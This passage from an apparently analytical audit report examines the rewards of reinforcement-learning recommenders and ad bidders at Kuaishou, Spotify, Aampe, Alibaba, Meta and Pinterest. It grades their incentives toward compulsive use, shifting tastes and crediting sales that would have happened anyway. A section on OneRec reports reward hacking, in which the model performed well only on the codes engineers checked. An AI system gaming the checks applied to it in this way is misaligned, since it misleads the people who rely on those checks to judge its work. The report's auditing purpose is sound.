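Two weeks may also be too short to show whether an effect is positive or negative. *Design Guidelines For Better Notifications UX* (Friedman, 2025) describes a Facebook experiment in which sending fewer notifications initially reduced traffic, but the loss gradually disappeared and eventually became a gain. According to Analytics at Meta's *Notifications* (2023), the company ran the experiment for a year, and by the end people who received fewer notifications were using Facebook more. A system trained on one-day returns and chosen in a 14-day test would probably not have used that policy.

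### An eleven-month trial of marketing messages

A much longer test comes from Aampe, which automates marketing messages for other businesses. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) followed 8.8 million people who had stopped using a delivery app. For 11 months, 90% of them received messages from Aampe's system and 10% received messages based on the app's usual rules. Marketers supplied and refined the content for the first four months, then left the system to run alone for the remaining seven.

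Abboud, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences*, explain its reward. The system adds up a person's actions in the app, with more weight on those that tend to accompany a goal such as a purchase and on those closest in time to the message. It then computes

(after − before, for the person who got the message) − (after − before, for similar people who didn't)

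within a fixed window around the message. This removes much of the activity that would have happened anyway, which the planner in STEPS may fail to do. The system is a bandit, so it gives a message no credit for anything after the window. It also chooses how often to send, yet the published reward includes neither a cost for sending nor a penalty for unsubscribing.

| Days per person with | Months 1–4 | Months 5–11 |
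|---|---|---|
| An app opening from a push | +65.3% | +57% |
| Any engagement | +2.8% | +2.4% |
| A purchase or similar goal | +0.3% | +0.2% |

The difference between the first two rows doesn't prove that people merely switched to entering through notifications, because the rows have different bases. If openings from pushes made up about 4% of engaged days at the start, a 65% increase in them would account for nearly all of the 2.8%. The last row is weak evidence of commercial value after the marketers had stepped back, since its margin of error in the later months was ±0.27 points.

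The system's advantage over the usual rules grew during the first phase, held steady for about four months and then declined. Jeunen and colleagues see the decline as a reason to keep marketers involved, since the system had run for months on the same stock of content. Fatigue with the messages would also explain the decline, but the study reports no figures on people who unsubscribed or turned off notifications. The trial also can't show whether the messages built habits, because it had no final period in which both groups received the same messages.

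An earlier trial of the same company's technology did measure unsubscribing. *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (Jeunen and Wheeler, 2025) studied a tax-filing app with 6.4 million users over two months. Emails from the automated system led to 21% fewer unsubscribes than rule-based emails sent at a similar frequency. Unsubscribes can therefore be lower even when the reward doesn't penalize them, perhaps because messages that suit people also get more responses. An auditor who finds no such penalty should not assume that harm increased.

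The tax trial also shows that measuring reward in a window around each message can favor getting people to act sooner, even if no more of them act overall. People who got the automated messages filed earlier, but by the deadline the two groups had filed at about the same rate. Jeunen and Wheeler say the reward captured and encouraged this acceleration, which is arguably a benefit for tax returns. In a delivery app, the same reward would count dinner ordered on Thursday instead of Friday as a gain if only Thursday fell inside the window.

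### Graded findings

| System | Finding | Grade | Assumption or missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo ads | Soft capping does not limit repetition that annoys people without reducing clicks | Derived | No hard cap applies as well |
| STEPS | Engineers can change the weight on revocations without retraining | Stated | The weight in live use is undetermined |
| STEPS | A person who has already been active earns no further positive reward | Stated | That the reward resets each day follows from the paper's one-day example |
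| STEPS | Bringing back regular users who have stayed away all day raises reward, even if they meant to stay away | Derived | Pushes can change their minds |
| STEPS | Annoyance short of revocation costs nothing unless it reduces activity that day | Derived | Revocation is the only harm in the penalty |
| STEPS | Losing a person's permission costs no more than one active day | Derived | Both count as 1, and the live weight stays within the training range |
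| STEPS | The planner gains by proposing times that the filter accepts | Stated | None |
| STEPS | The planner exploits the filter's mistakes | Undetermined | An independent check of accepted requests |
| STEPS | The planner gets credit for visits that would have happened anyway | Derived | Blocked requests earn zero even if the person visits later |
| STEPS | The system builds habits over several days | Undetermined | The period that returns cover, and tests that run for months |
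| Aampe | Moving activity into the window after a message raises reward | Derived | Stated for the tax app; the length of the window is undisclosed |
| Aampe | Unsubscribing carries no direct penalty | Derived | The published reward is complete |

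## Auditing feeds trained on watch time and return visits

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose two main feeds reach 400 million people a day, has published designs for recommendation systems that are rewarded for quick return visits, watch time, and lasting ties between viewers and creators. Spotify has published a design for one that is rewarded for months of listening to a podcast.

| System | What it chooses | Main reward | How far ahead it looks |
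|---|---|---|---|
| RLUR (Kuaishou, 2023) | Weights for ranking videos | Short gaps between visits | About 20 visits |
| OneRec (Kuaishou, 2025) | Videos | A learned preference score | One video |
| OneRec-V2 (Kuaishou, 2025) | Videos | Unusually long plays, minus dislikes | One video |
| User-author system (Kuaishou, 2025) | How much to adjust a creator's ranking | Clicks, views, follows and gifts | About 10 interactions with that creator |
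| Podcast recommender (Spotify, 2024) | Shows that are new to the listener | Days spent listening to the show | 60 days |

### Rewarding a quick return

RLUR is trained to make people return to the app sooner. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) reports that Kuaishou has fully launched it. Each time the app requests more videos, other models predict how the person would respond to each candidate, such as whether they would watch most of it, like it or follow its creator. RLUR sets the weight of each of eight such predictions, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. The state includes the person's age, gender and location, statistics on past behavior, feedback from the last three requests, and features of the candidate videos.

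The main objective is to minimize

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the time between the end of this visit and the start of the next, T₂ is the gap after that, and so on. The discount factor is 0.95 per visit, with no discounting within a visit, so the effective horizon is 20 visits. That is 20 days for someone who opens the app once a day and two days for someone who opens it ten times a day.

The objective used by Cai and colleagues favors compulsive checking over one long visit a day, even if the once-a-day viewer enjoys the app more. They treat return visits as a reflection of satisfaction, so the objective minimizes the discounted total of the gaps between visits. That total is 440 hours for someone who watches for two hours every evening, with gaps of 22 hours, and about 80 hours for someone who glances at the app every four hours.

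*SaFRO* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Kuaishou system that uses reinforcement learning for video search, where the learned policy also sets ranking weights. The system's satisfaction reward goes up if the person searches again soon or returns the next day, but drops to zero if the next search rephrases the last one, because the person probably didn't find what they wanted. RLUR has no comparable test for visits people make out of boredom or habit.

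### Predicted gaps and missing people

In training, RLUR divides each gap by a prediction of how long the person would stay away and caps the result at 3. The prediction is

predicted gap = H × chance of staying away for at least H

where H is a fixed length of time, set so that 60% of gaps are shorter. The division reduces noise from causes outside the app, but it also changes what the system can gain from a habit.

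Suppose H is 10 hours and the prediction model gives someone a 50% chance of returning sooner, so the predicted gap is 5 hours. A return after 4 hours scores 0.8. The person then becomes a habitual checker, and the model raises the chance to 90%, which cuts the predicted gap to 1 hour. A return after 2 hours now scores 2, which is worse, even though the real gap has halved. Once the prediction model accounts for a habit, the habit can worsen the system's score. Whether this happens in practice depends on the prediction model's inputs, which Cai and colleagues do not list.

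The system can measure the length of an absence only when the person comes back. If Kuaishou drops the records of people who never return, the system receives no return-time penalty for losing them. Giving every very long absence the maximum score of 3 would fix this, but the paper does not explain how training handles these cases.

RLUR also has a second reward, which adds the seconds a person spends watching to the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, so a like is worth the same as one second of watching. The policy gives the estimated totals of the two rewards a weight of 1.0 each, even though their units are very different. Unless Kuaishou rescales them, one extra second of watching makes up for a person taking twice as long as predicted to return. The system may therefore mostly optimize watch time, although its builders present it as optimizing retention.

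Kuaishou compared RLUR with an automatic search for good ranking weights in a live test that lasted more than 100 days. With RLUR, app opens rose by 0.450% and daily active users by 0.2%. Next-day retention rose by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%, and the company considers a 0.01% change in retention significant. Because opens rose more than daily users, people who used the app on a given day must have opened it at least 0.25% more often. That fits the incentive to encourage frequent checking, but these figures don't show whether people were glad of the extra visits.

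### Watch time and easier tastes

A reward for watch time can favor changing what people like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone watches each hobby video for 20 seconds and each comedy clip for 18, but every comedy clip they see makes them watch later ones for 0.1 seconds longer. Over the next 100 videos, showing only the hobby produces 2,000 seconds of watch time, while showing only comedy produces 2,295. If the system adds up watch time over fewer than 41 videos, showing only the hobby produces more.

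The person in this example ends up with tastes that are easier to satisfy, which counts as success under the reward. If videos can shift tastes, RLUR's second reward creates an incentive to shift them, because its estimate also covers later requests. None of the published rewards in the table penalizes shifting the viewer's preferences.

YouTube's early reinforcement learning systems optimized over shorter horizons. One 2019 system used REINFORCE, a method that makes actions more likely if high rewards followed them, to pick candidate videos based on the viewer's history. Another system from that year, SlateQ, chose the page of videos to offer after each video ended. It estimated a long-term value for each video and assumed that a page's value was the sum of its videos' values. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024) explain in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* that SlateQ optimized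 total engagement time until the session ended, which they take to mean until the viewer left the app or returned to the home screen. SlateQ could increase its reward by changing a viewer's mood or interests during a session, but the reward didn't include visits the next day.

Rewarding session length can influence people even when the system makes just one small choice. *KLAN* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kuaishou decides which page people see when they open the app. The system's reinforcement learning component earns reward for the length of the session that follows. The designers noticed that people who use several pages are more active than those who use only one, and they hope to get some single-page users to use more pages. This influence is intended, although the correlation may exist because active people explore more. In live tests, the full system raised daily active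 users by 0.205%.

### OneRec's learned preference score

RLUR adjusts the weights of an existing ranker, whereas OneRec generates its recommendations directly. According to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), OneRec's state includes the person's age and gender, their 20 most recent interactions, 256 videos they responded well to, and a compressed history of up to 100,000 videos. Each action is a short code that identifies a video.

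The main reward is the *P-Score*, a neural network's estimate of how much a user would like a video. Engineers train that network on clicks, likes, watch time and other responses. For a random 1% of users in the training stream, OneRec generates 512 candidates and the P-Score network rates each one. Training makes OneRec more likely to generate the candidates with above-average ratings and less likely to generate the others.

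Kuaishou calls this reinforcement learning, but each video's rating doesn't depend on what the person does afterwards, so in terms of horizon OneRec is a contextual bandit. Training doesn't reward it for shifting tastes now to get more watching later, as in the comedy strategy above. An outer loop could still favor such a strategy, because Kuaishou judges versions by time spent in the app and by how many days people are active over a week.

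In a one-week test on 5% of traffic, OneRec on its own roughly matched the company's older system. When the reward model also picked the best of OneRec's candidates, time in the app rose 0.54% on Kuaishou and 1.24% on Kuaishou Lite, a separate version of the app. OneRec then replaced the older system for about a quarter of requests.

The engineers also tested a simpler reward, the predicted probability that a person would view the video. With 32 candidates per request, reinforcement learning on this reward increased watch time by 3.17% over the older system but cut the number of videos people watched by 9.87%. Time per video rose by about 14%, compared with 6% for the same model without reinforcement learning. The engineers caution that longer viewing does not necessarily mean better recommendations. They prefer the P-Score, which increased both watch time and the number of videos watched.

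### Reward hacking in OneRec

OneRec's engineers report slight reward hacking in their experiments with predicted viewing. Training on candidates from the current model, instead of an earlier one, raised the predicted reward by 5.61%. But the gain in time spent in the app rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%. The engineers blame their definition of the reward.

In a clearer example, the model learned to do well on whichever video identification codes the engineers checked. Reinforcement learning had caused more than half of the codes to match no real video, so the engineers added a reward for valid codes. When they checked only the five most probable codes out of 128, those five were soon valid every time, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell. When they checked five at random instead, overall validity reached 95%.

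OneRec also showed people more videos from content farms, which mostly recut and repost other people's material, unless a filter removed them afterwards. The engineers reduced the P-Score of these videos whenever their share exceeded a chosen limit. The videos' exposure fell by 9.59%, and watch time held steady. This correction worked because Kuaishou had already identified the problem and could label the videos, so it does nothing about content that exploits viewers in ways nobody has labeled.

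### Does direct feedback show real preferences?

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives the risk of reward hacking as one reason for redesigning OneRec. It argues that a policy can exploit patterns or biases in a reward model, whereas feedback from users directly reflects their real preferences. To keep the system simple, the engineers left the reward model out of the main live test and trained OneRec-V2 only on direct user feedback.

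It scores a video by comparing how long the person played it with how long they played earlier videos of similar length. If they played it for longer than 80% of those, it scores 0.8. Videos scoring in the top quarter of a training batch get a reward of +1, unless the person gave them a "dislike" or similar negative feedback, in which case they get −1. All others get 0.

Direct feedback solves part of the problem, because the policy can't exploit a reward model's errors once that model is removed. Comparing each person's watch time with their own history also removes the advantage of long videos. Under this comparison, getting someone to watch everything for longer brings no lasting gain, because their baseline rises too.

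The step from feedback to preference is much weaker. A video that holds someone's attention with a false promise of a surprise at the end can earn +1. A person who regrets the last half hour of watching but never presses "dislike" has given the system only positive or neutral feedback. OneRec's first report warned that more viewing time need not mean better recommendations, and this applies as much to actual viewing time as to predicted viewing time.

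Two of the team's experiments also complicate the premise. In the first, engineers trained the new reward only on videos that the older recommender had chosen. On Kuaishou, watch time rose by 1.054%, but people watched 0.901% fewer videos and wrote 4.982% fewer comments. Videos watched and comments both rose once training included videos that OneRec itself had recommended. The choice of training data therefore matters, but including OneRec's own recommendations also feeds the system's influence on people back into its training.

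The second experiment compared the old and new rewards in the same model. On Kuaishou, comments rose by 15.472% with the reward model and 0.944% with direct feedback, while time in the app rose by 0.269% and 0.299%, respectively. The engineers conclude that different rewards lead to different model preferences. By the same reasoning, designers who count playing time and ignore comments are choosing which behavior to encourage, and they cannot leave that choice to user feedback.

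Compared with the first version, OneRec-V2 increased time in the app by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite. The number of days people were active over a week rose by 0.069% on Kuaishou and 0.034% on Kuaishou Lite. Kuaishou Lite had the larger gain in time but the smaller gain in return visits, so neither measure is a reliable substitute for the other.

In a separate test, OneRec-V2 handled every request instead of only some. Views of new videos with little viewing history fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou, and "cluster density", apparently a measure of how similar the recommended videos are, rose by 11.7%. OneRec-V2 optimizes only one video ahead, so its reward can't have trained it to narrow recommendations as a long-term strategy. Narrower recommendations may still narrow people's tastes, and later training data would reflect the change. The engineers call the trend a critical challenge.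 They also plan to have the model optimize long-term value directly, which would create an incentive, absent from the current design, to shift people's tastes.

### Rewarding ties between viewers and creators

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Kuaishou system that follows the relationship between one viewer and one creator. Its state includes features of both, their past interactions (such as total watch time and number of gifts), and the time since they last interacted. Its action raises or lowers the ranking of that creator's videos or live streams for that viewer.

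The system gives a separate reward of 1 when the viewer clicks, watches for long enough, follows the creator or sends a virtual gift. It estimates a long-term value for each of these four rewards, and engineers choose which values to use. For live streams on Kwai, Kuaishou's international app, they used the values for follows and gifts.

The discount factor listed for the experiments is 0.9 per interaction, so despite the word "lifelong", the effective horizon is ten interactions, or more than two months for a pair who meet once a week. The logs have many gaps, and engineers could link only 47% of interactions to the pair's previous one. They therefore trained a neural network to predict what the relationship will look like at the pair's next interaction, and the system learns from that prediction for every interaction, including a pair's first. The estimated value of a long relationship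 depends heavily on how good those predictions are.

The incentive to build attachment is deliberate, since the stated aim is to strengthen the "mutual stickiness" between viewer and creator. Li and colleagues found that platform revenue rises with the number of viewers who both follow a creator and often send gifts. A strong tie can be good for both sides, as when a musician finds loyal fans. But a gift earns the same reward whether the viewer can easily afford it or sends it out of loneliness and later regrets it.

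Between July and October 2024, Kuaishou tested the system on 20% of Kwai users, more than 20 million people:

| Measure | Change | Reported 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +38.64% | 13.43% to 60.31% |
| People sending gifts each week | +5.37% | 0.11% to 8.71% |
| New followers for creators | +8.28% | 0.91% to 14.38% |
| Close viewer-creator ties | +5.85% | 1.34% to 8.93% |

If the revenue comes from gifts, most of the increase came from a rise of about 32% in spending per giver, rather than from growth in the number of givers. The reward does not include the size of a gift, but optimizing it could still produce this result by encouraging people to give more often or by matching big spenders with creators they like. The distribution of spending would help distinguish a broad increase from heavy spending by a few people, but Li and colleagues do not report it.

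The figures also need some caution, more about the size of the effect than its direction. The intervals are wide, and they are not centered on the estimates, although the method the paper names should produce centered intervals.

A second test, on Kuaishou's short-video feed, used a value based on watch time instead of gifts. Watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. Whether the system has an incentive to encourage spending depends on which value the engineers choose, so an auditor would have to check each feed separately.

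### Rewarding months of listening

Spotify's podcast recommender looks 60 days ahead for every listener, and its builders openly design it to form habits. Maystre and colleagues believe that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction largely by helping people form lasting habits with particular shows. The system, which now serves hundreds of millions of listeners, ranks shows that are new to a person by

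score = p × (1 + d)

where p is the chance that the person tries the show and d is the number of days on which they are then expected to return to it within about two months. A show with a 10% chance of a first listen and one expected return day scores 0.2. A show with a 6% chance and nine return days scores 0.6, so the second show wins even though fewer people will try it.

The state for these recommendations is a summary of the person's tastes and their current context, such as the time of day. To estimate d, Spotify looks at how often people with similar tastes returned to the show after discovering it. It then adds this estimate to an existing model of p. This is much simpler than the value learning in RLUR. The system can favor shows that people come back to, but it cannot plan a series of recommendations that changes someone's tastes.

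In the first live test, each person received one recommendation on the home screen, and Spotify followed them for 60 days. The new method led to fewer first listens than recommending the show people were most likely to try. But people spent 81% more minutes with the recommended show and listened to it on 32% more days. These figures cover only the 63% of people for whom the tested methods did not all pick the same show. The median number of minutes also rose by more than 80%.

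In a second test, the method ranked a row of podcasts on the home screen for nine weeks. Total podcast listening in week eight was 1.7% higher, and 5.4% more people found a show they listened to on at least three days and for at least two hours. The effect took many weeks to build, so a short test would have underestimated it.

Coming back to a podcast for weeks is better evidence of value than a click or one long viewing session. People often want help finding a show they will stick with, so building that habit may serve them. But the reward counts days of listening, not whether people are glad they listened, so a news show that someone anxiously checks every morning would also score well.

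The score also ignores what the new show replaces. If someone gives up another podcast for it, the reward still counts every day they listen to the new show as a gain. The 1.7% increase shows that the new listening did not only replace other podcasts, but it may have replaced music, sleep or other activities. Spotify also has a commercial interest in which habits people form. Editors chose the shows in the first test from podcasts exclusive to Spotify, so anyone who formed a habit with one had another reason to keep using the app.

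### Feeds published in 2026

Among the systems published in 2026, YouTube's watch page and Kuaishou's video search use reinforcement learning. Pinterest's home feed does not, and gets its longer horizon by predicting later actions within a session. Like OneRec, SaFRO rates several alternatives for the same situation and learns from the comparison, without estimating the value of later situations. SaFRO's reward can still depend on what happens the next day, because it includes whether the person returns.

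In the code X released for its "For You" feed in January 2026, a neural network predicts how likely a person is to take actions such as liking, replying to or reposting a post, or blocking its author. The feed then ranks posts by a weighted sum of these predictions. This is supervised prediction, not reinforcement learning, and the formula includes no future reward. But if X tunes the weights by their effect on return visits, the tuning could act as an outer loop with a longer horizon, as it can at Pinterest.

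### Graded findings

| System | Finding | Grade | Assumption or missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLUR | Frequent brief visits score better than one long visit a day | Derived | Applies to the objective before division by the predicted gap |
| RLUR | Building a lasting habit of checking raises reward | Undetermined | What information the gap prediction uses |
| RLUR | Losing someone for good costs nothing in return time | Undetermined | How training treats people who never come back |
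| RLUR | Watch time counts for more than return time | Derived | Kuaishou does not rescale the two rewards |
| RLUR | Making tastes easier to satisfy raises reward | Derived | Recommendations can shift tastes |
| SlateQ | Visits after the session earn nothing | Derived | The published account of the reward is complete |
| OneRec | Training raised predicted reward more than real results | Stated | None |
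| OneRec, both versions | Training gives no credit for shifting tastes to increase later watching | Derived | Live tests could still select for it |
| OneRec-V2 | Direct feedback shows what people really prefer | Undetermined | A measure of satisfaction that does not rely on watch time |
| User-author system | Strengthening a viewer's attachment to a creator raises reward | Stated | None |
| User-author system | Gifts that viewers regret earn full reward | Derived | The published reward is complete |
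| User-author system | The extra revenue comes from a small number of heavy spenders | Undetermined | The distribution of spending |
| Spotify | Forming a listening habit raises reward | Stated | None |
| Spotify | Listening that replaces another show counts as a gain | Derived | None |
| Spotify | Listeners are glad to have the habits they form | Undetermined | Surveys, or tests that let people choose |

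## Auditing advertising systems that bid, pace and rank

Most feeds also carry ads, and platforms usually choose them by auction. When a person scrolls to an ad slot, the advertisers who want to reach that person bid for it. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Thousands of these auctions take place every second, so advertisers rarely bid by hand. They give the platform a budget, an end date and often a target cost, and an automatic bidder does the rest. A common formula is

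bid = bid level × predicted chance of a conversion

where a *conversion* is the action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or a sign-up. The bidder raises or lowers the bid level to spread the budget over time, which is called *pacing*.

Some platforms use reinforcement learning to set the bid level, and others use it to tune the formula that ranks ads. Meta has also used it to include an ad's later effects in that ad's score. Only this last design gives the system much incentive to change the people who see the ads.

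### Bidders that manage a budget

Alibaba published two early designs in 2018. In *Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a bidder to win the most valuable ad slots it could on a fixed budget, and evaluated it on large real datasets. The other design ran live in search advertising. Rawat explains that its engineers first tried to model each auction as a step, but single auctions were too noisy for a policy learned on one day to work on the next. They switched to hourly steps, which were much more regular.

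Meta's bidder sets a bid level every minute. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to adjust the parameters of a bidding formula already in use. They used neural networks only during training, so the live system is still a formula that engineers can inspect. The training data covered about 200,000 campaigns in which Meta had randomly varied bids by around 5%. According to Rawat, even this much variation reduced performance by about half a percent while it lasted.

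Pinterest's learned policy affects individual bids less directly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest*, Zhou, Loh and colleagues (2026) kept the company's feedback controller, which compares results so far with a target and corrects the bids every few seconds. Once a day, the learned policy chooses how strongly each campaign's controller should react.

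| | Alibaba search ads | Meta | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Remaining budget, hour, and hourly totals such as clicks and cost | Mainly the campaign's own progress, such as the share of budget spent and the average past bid | Days left, budget, spending target, and the previous day's click rate, cost per click and revenue |
| Action | One of 100 settings, each hour | A bid level, each minute | One of nine controller settings, each day |
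| Reward | Value of purchases | Value of the auctions won | Share of budget spent and cost per click, both relative to the old settings |
| Horizon | The rest of the day | The rest of the campaign, up to a week, with γ = 0.9998 per minute | One day (γ = 0) |

The gains at Meta and Pinterest were small. Meta reported that its performance metric rose by less than 0.2% and that revenue rose in both of its tests. In Pinterest's seven-day test, cost per click fell by 0.25% while revenue stayed flat.

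### Little reason to shape users

None of these states describes an individual user, but a system can still increase its reward by changing something it does not observe. An ad might make somebody like a brand, and that person might buy from it later in the same campaign. A diagram of Meta's bidder therefore contains a path from the bid through the person's tastes to the reward.

The bidder can do very little to increase its reward by changing users' tastes. Each minute, it sets one bid level for all the auctions a campaign enters, which can be thousands, so it cannot single out people whose tastes are easy to change. It also receives no information about how tastes have changed, and its reward stops when the campaign ends. Alibaba's bidder planned only to the end of the day, and Pinterest's gets no credit for anything that happens after the current day. The audit therefore finds little incentive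 for these bidders to shape users. Advertisers may well want to change people's tastes through the content of their ads, but the bidder doesn't control that content.

### How the end of the budget is scored

Meta's reward counts the value of the auctions won and treats the budget only as a limit, so money left unspent when the campaign ends adds nothing to the reward. Suppose a campaign has $60 left in its final hour, and a conversion that cost $10 all week now costs $60. Buying it still increases the reward. This suits an advertiser who has to use the budget or lose it, but not one who would rather keep the $60.

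Discounting creates the opposite incentive. At 0.9998 per minute, a conversion at the end of a week-long campaign counts for 13% of one at the start, so training favors buying conversions early even if they will be somewhat cheaper later. The existing formula limits how far the bidder can shift spending earlier, and Korenkevych and colleagues do not report how the timing of spending changed.

Pinterest's engineers dealt with the deadline by hand. The system scores each controller setting as

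predicted change in budget spent − β × predicted change in cost per click

where β falls in a straight line over the last seven days and reaches zero on the final day. Early in a campaign, unspent money rolls over, so the system can wait for cheaper clicks. At the end, it puts all the weight on spending. Although γ is 0, the system follows a week-long plan, which an auditor who looked only at the discount factor would miss.

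The evidence on whether advertisers pay more as a result is mixed. Among campaigns that ended during the live test, revenue rose by 0.43% and cost per click by 0.18%. In the two months after launch, campaigns in their last week spent 0.60% more of their budgets than a small comparison group but paid 0.72% less per click. Zhou and colleagues did not test these later differences for statistical significance.

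A budget planner at Alibaba shows how a reward can overvalue the last day. Duan, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptable Budget Planner for Enhancing Budget-Constrained Auto-Bidding in Online Advertising*, trained it to divide each advertiser's daily budget among the hours of the day. Its state consists of the advertiser's budget and the plans, costs and results of previous days. To encourage steady improvement, the reward is the value won today minus the value won yesterday. Added up over T days, almost everything cancels:

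(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_{T−1}) = V_T − V₀

where V₀ is the value won on the day before the planner's first change. Suppose V₀ is 100. A planner that wins 110 on each of the next three days earns a total reward of 10. One that wins 60, 60 and then 120 earns 20, although it delivers 90 less to the advertiser. A discount factor slightly below 1 would give the middle days only a little weight.

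In a six-day live test with 1,000 advertisers, conversions rose consistently only from the fourth day. A planner that needs a few days to learn about each advertiser could produce this pattern, but so could a reward that favors later days. Alibaba limited the size of the planner's adjustments, which also limits how much early performance it can give up for later gains.

### Credited and incremental conversions

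The bidding formula sets higher bids for people who are likely to convert, including those who would convert without the ad. Advertising systems often credit a conversion to the last ad the person encountered before converting. *Incremental* conversions are those that would not have happened without the ad.

In this invented example, a shop can afford to show its ad to 1,000 people. It can choose 1,000 regular customers, of whom 100 would buy without the ad and 110 would buy with it, or 1,000 strangers, of whom 10 would buy without the ad and 40 with it.

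| Who sees the ad | Credited purchases | Incremental purchases | Total purchases by both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| Strangers | 40 | 30 | 140 |
| Regular customers | 110 | 10 | 120 |

If a bidder moves the budget from strangers to regular customers, credited purchases rise from 40 to 110 while incremental purchases fall from 30 to 10. The reported cost per purchase drops by almost two thirds, even though the shop makes 20 fewer sales.

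*Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (2026) shows that maximizing conversions among everyone, whether or not they see an ad, is the same as maximizing incremental conversions, because the number of people who would convert without ads doesn't depend on the policy. Several recent papers on allocating ad budgets use a different goal, maximizing conversions only among the people who see the ad.

TikTok has measured the difference in its own spending on ads that attract new users. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, define the *cannibalization rate* as

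1 − incremental conversions / credited conversions

which is 25% for the strangers in the example and 91% for the regular customers. Across several markets, the number of new users credited to ads was consistently higher than the number that experiments showed the ads had brought in. TikTok used these experiments to correct its daily figures and then adjusted its budgets. The measured cannibalization rate fell by about 15 percentage points, although without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much of the fall the correction caused. The error can also run the other way, since the rate is negative when ads bring in people whom the credit rule misses.

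The reward published by Korenkevych and colleagues has no term for what would have happened without the ad. Unless Meta already adjusts the value of a conversion for this, its bidder gets full reward for purchases people would have made anyway. Most of this problem comes from outside the learned part, because the predicted chance of a conversion determines which people attract high bids. The learned part can worsen it only through timing, for example by bidding more at hours when many people were about to buy.

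Targeting incremental effects is feasible in production. LinkedIn's system for marketing messages does it, and Wei and colleagues report that it raised the company's main measure of long-term value by 7.20%.

### Bidders that affect one another

A learned bidder often competes against copies of itself. In Alibaba's search ads, the learned bidder increased purchase value per unit of cost by 35.04% for ten ads that did not compete for the same keywords. Among 1,000 competing ads, the gain was 6.29%. The two tests covered different ads, so competition may not explain the whole drop. But when Alibaba rewarded each bidder in the larger test for the total value won by all advertisers as well as its own, the gain rose to 13.01%.

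One way to gain from rivals is to use up their budgets. In a second-price auction, a losing bid can set the price that the winner pays. Suppose a rival has $100 and usually pays $1 per slot. If a losing bidder pushes the price to $2, the rival runs out of money after 50 slots instead of 100, and later slots may become cheaper:

higher bid → rival's remaining budget → later prices → reward

Meta's bidder has a long enough horizon for training to reward this strategy. But the bidder has little information about rivals, a single campaign usually has little effect on the market, and the random bid changes in the logs were small, so it is unclear whether training could find the strategy. Pinterest's bidder could gain from it only within the same day.

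Bidders can also do better if they all bid less. In a second-price auction, a bidder that lowers its bid pays the same for any slot it still wins, but others may pay less. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *PlatformBid*, built a simulator in which 48 automatic bidders compete. They warn that bidders may collectively lower their bids, particularly when conversions are rare, which they describe as collusion. The lower bids might instead come from each bidder trying to make a limited budget last, and the paper gives no figures that separate the two explanations. The simulator has a floor price, set at 80% of the lowest winning cost in the original data, to protect the platform's revenue.

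### Tuning how ads are ranked

Winning an ad auction often depends on more than the bid. At Pinterest, an ad's ranking score is

score = predicted revenue + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the predicted chances of responses such as a click or a purchase, and w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights. An ad can win only if its predicted revenue reaches a minimum called the reserve price. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, trained a policy to choose the weights and the reserve price for each request from 1,000 combinations.

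Unlike the bidders, this system has detailed information about the user in its state, including age, gender, location, past activity on Pinterest and purchases elsewhere. The reward is the predicted revenue from the ad plus an estimate of its value to the user, based on predicted clicks, visits of more than 30 seconds to the advertiser's page, and conversions. The discount factor is 0, so the system can take advantage of users' existing traits but gets no reward for changing them. Pinterest has since used a similar one-step design to set the weights in its home feed.

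On the traffic that the policy controlled, the click rate rose 9.71% with no significant change in revenue. When the engineers rewarded revenue alone, revenue rose 0.23%, but the click rate fell 0.74% and the conversion rate fell 6.29%.

The engineers chose a reward that gives no weight to user value for campaigns in which advertisers pay for views. An alternative that rewarded clicks raised the click rate for those campaigns by 15.87%, but it cut their revenue by 1.43% and their views by 2.41%. The engineers considered the loss of views inconsistent with what these advertisers wanted. A "user value" term can therefore have zero weight for a whole class of ads, so an auditor should check its weight for each type of campaign.

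The policy also sets higher reserve prices for people who have often converted. Yang and colleagues suggest that this earns more from advertisers, who value such people highly. But the published reward uses what advertisers bid, not what they pay, so a higher reserve price raises the reward only by changing which ad appears. The paper does not explain how training handles requests for which no ad reaches the reserve price. If those requests are missing from the data, high reserve prices will look more profitable than they are.

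### Rewarding an ad's later effects

Meta's long-term system, unlike its bidder, does have a clear reason to change users. Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, ranked ads by

(1 − α) × bid × predicted chance of a conversion + α × Q

where Q is the estimated number of conversions, now and later, if the person sees this ad. They set α at 0.96, which sounds as if Q dominates, but the two parts are on different scales and the engineers kept Q's share of the score below 8%.

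The state combines the person's demographics, past responses to ads, and interests inferred from activity elsewhere on the platform. The action is the choice of ad, and the reward is 1 if the person does what the ad promotes. The engineers set an effective horizon of 15 days, which they equate with a discount factor of about 0.8 per day. At that rate, a reward 15 days away has almost no weight.

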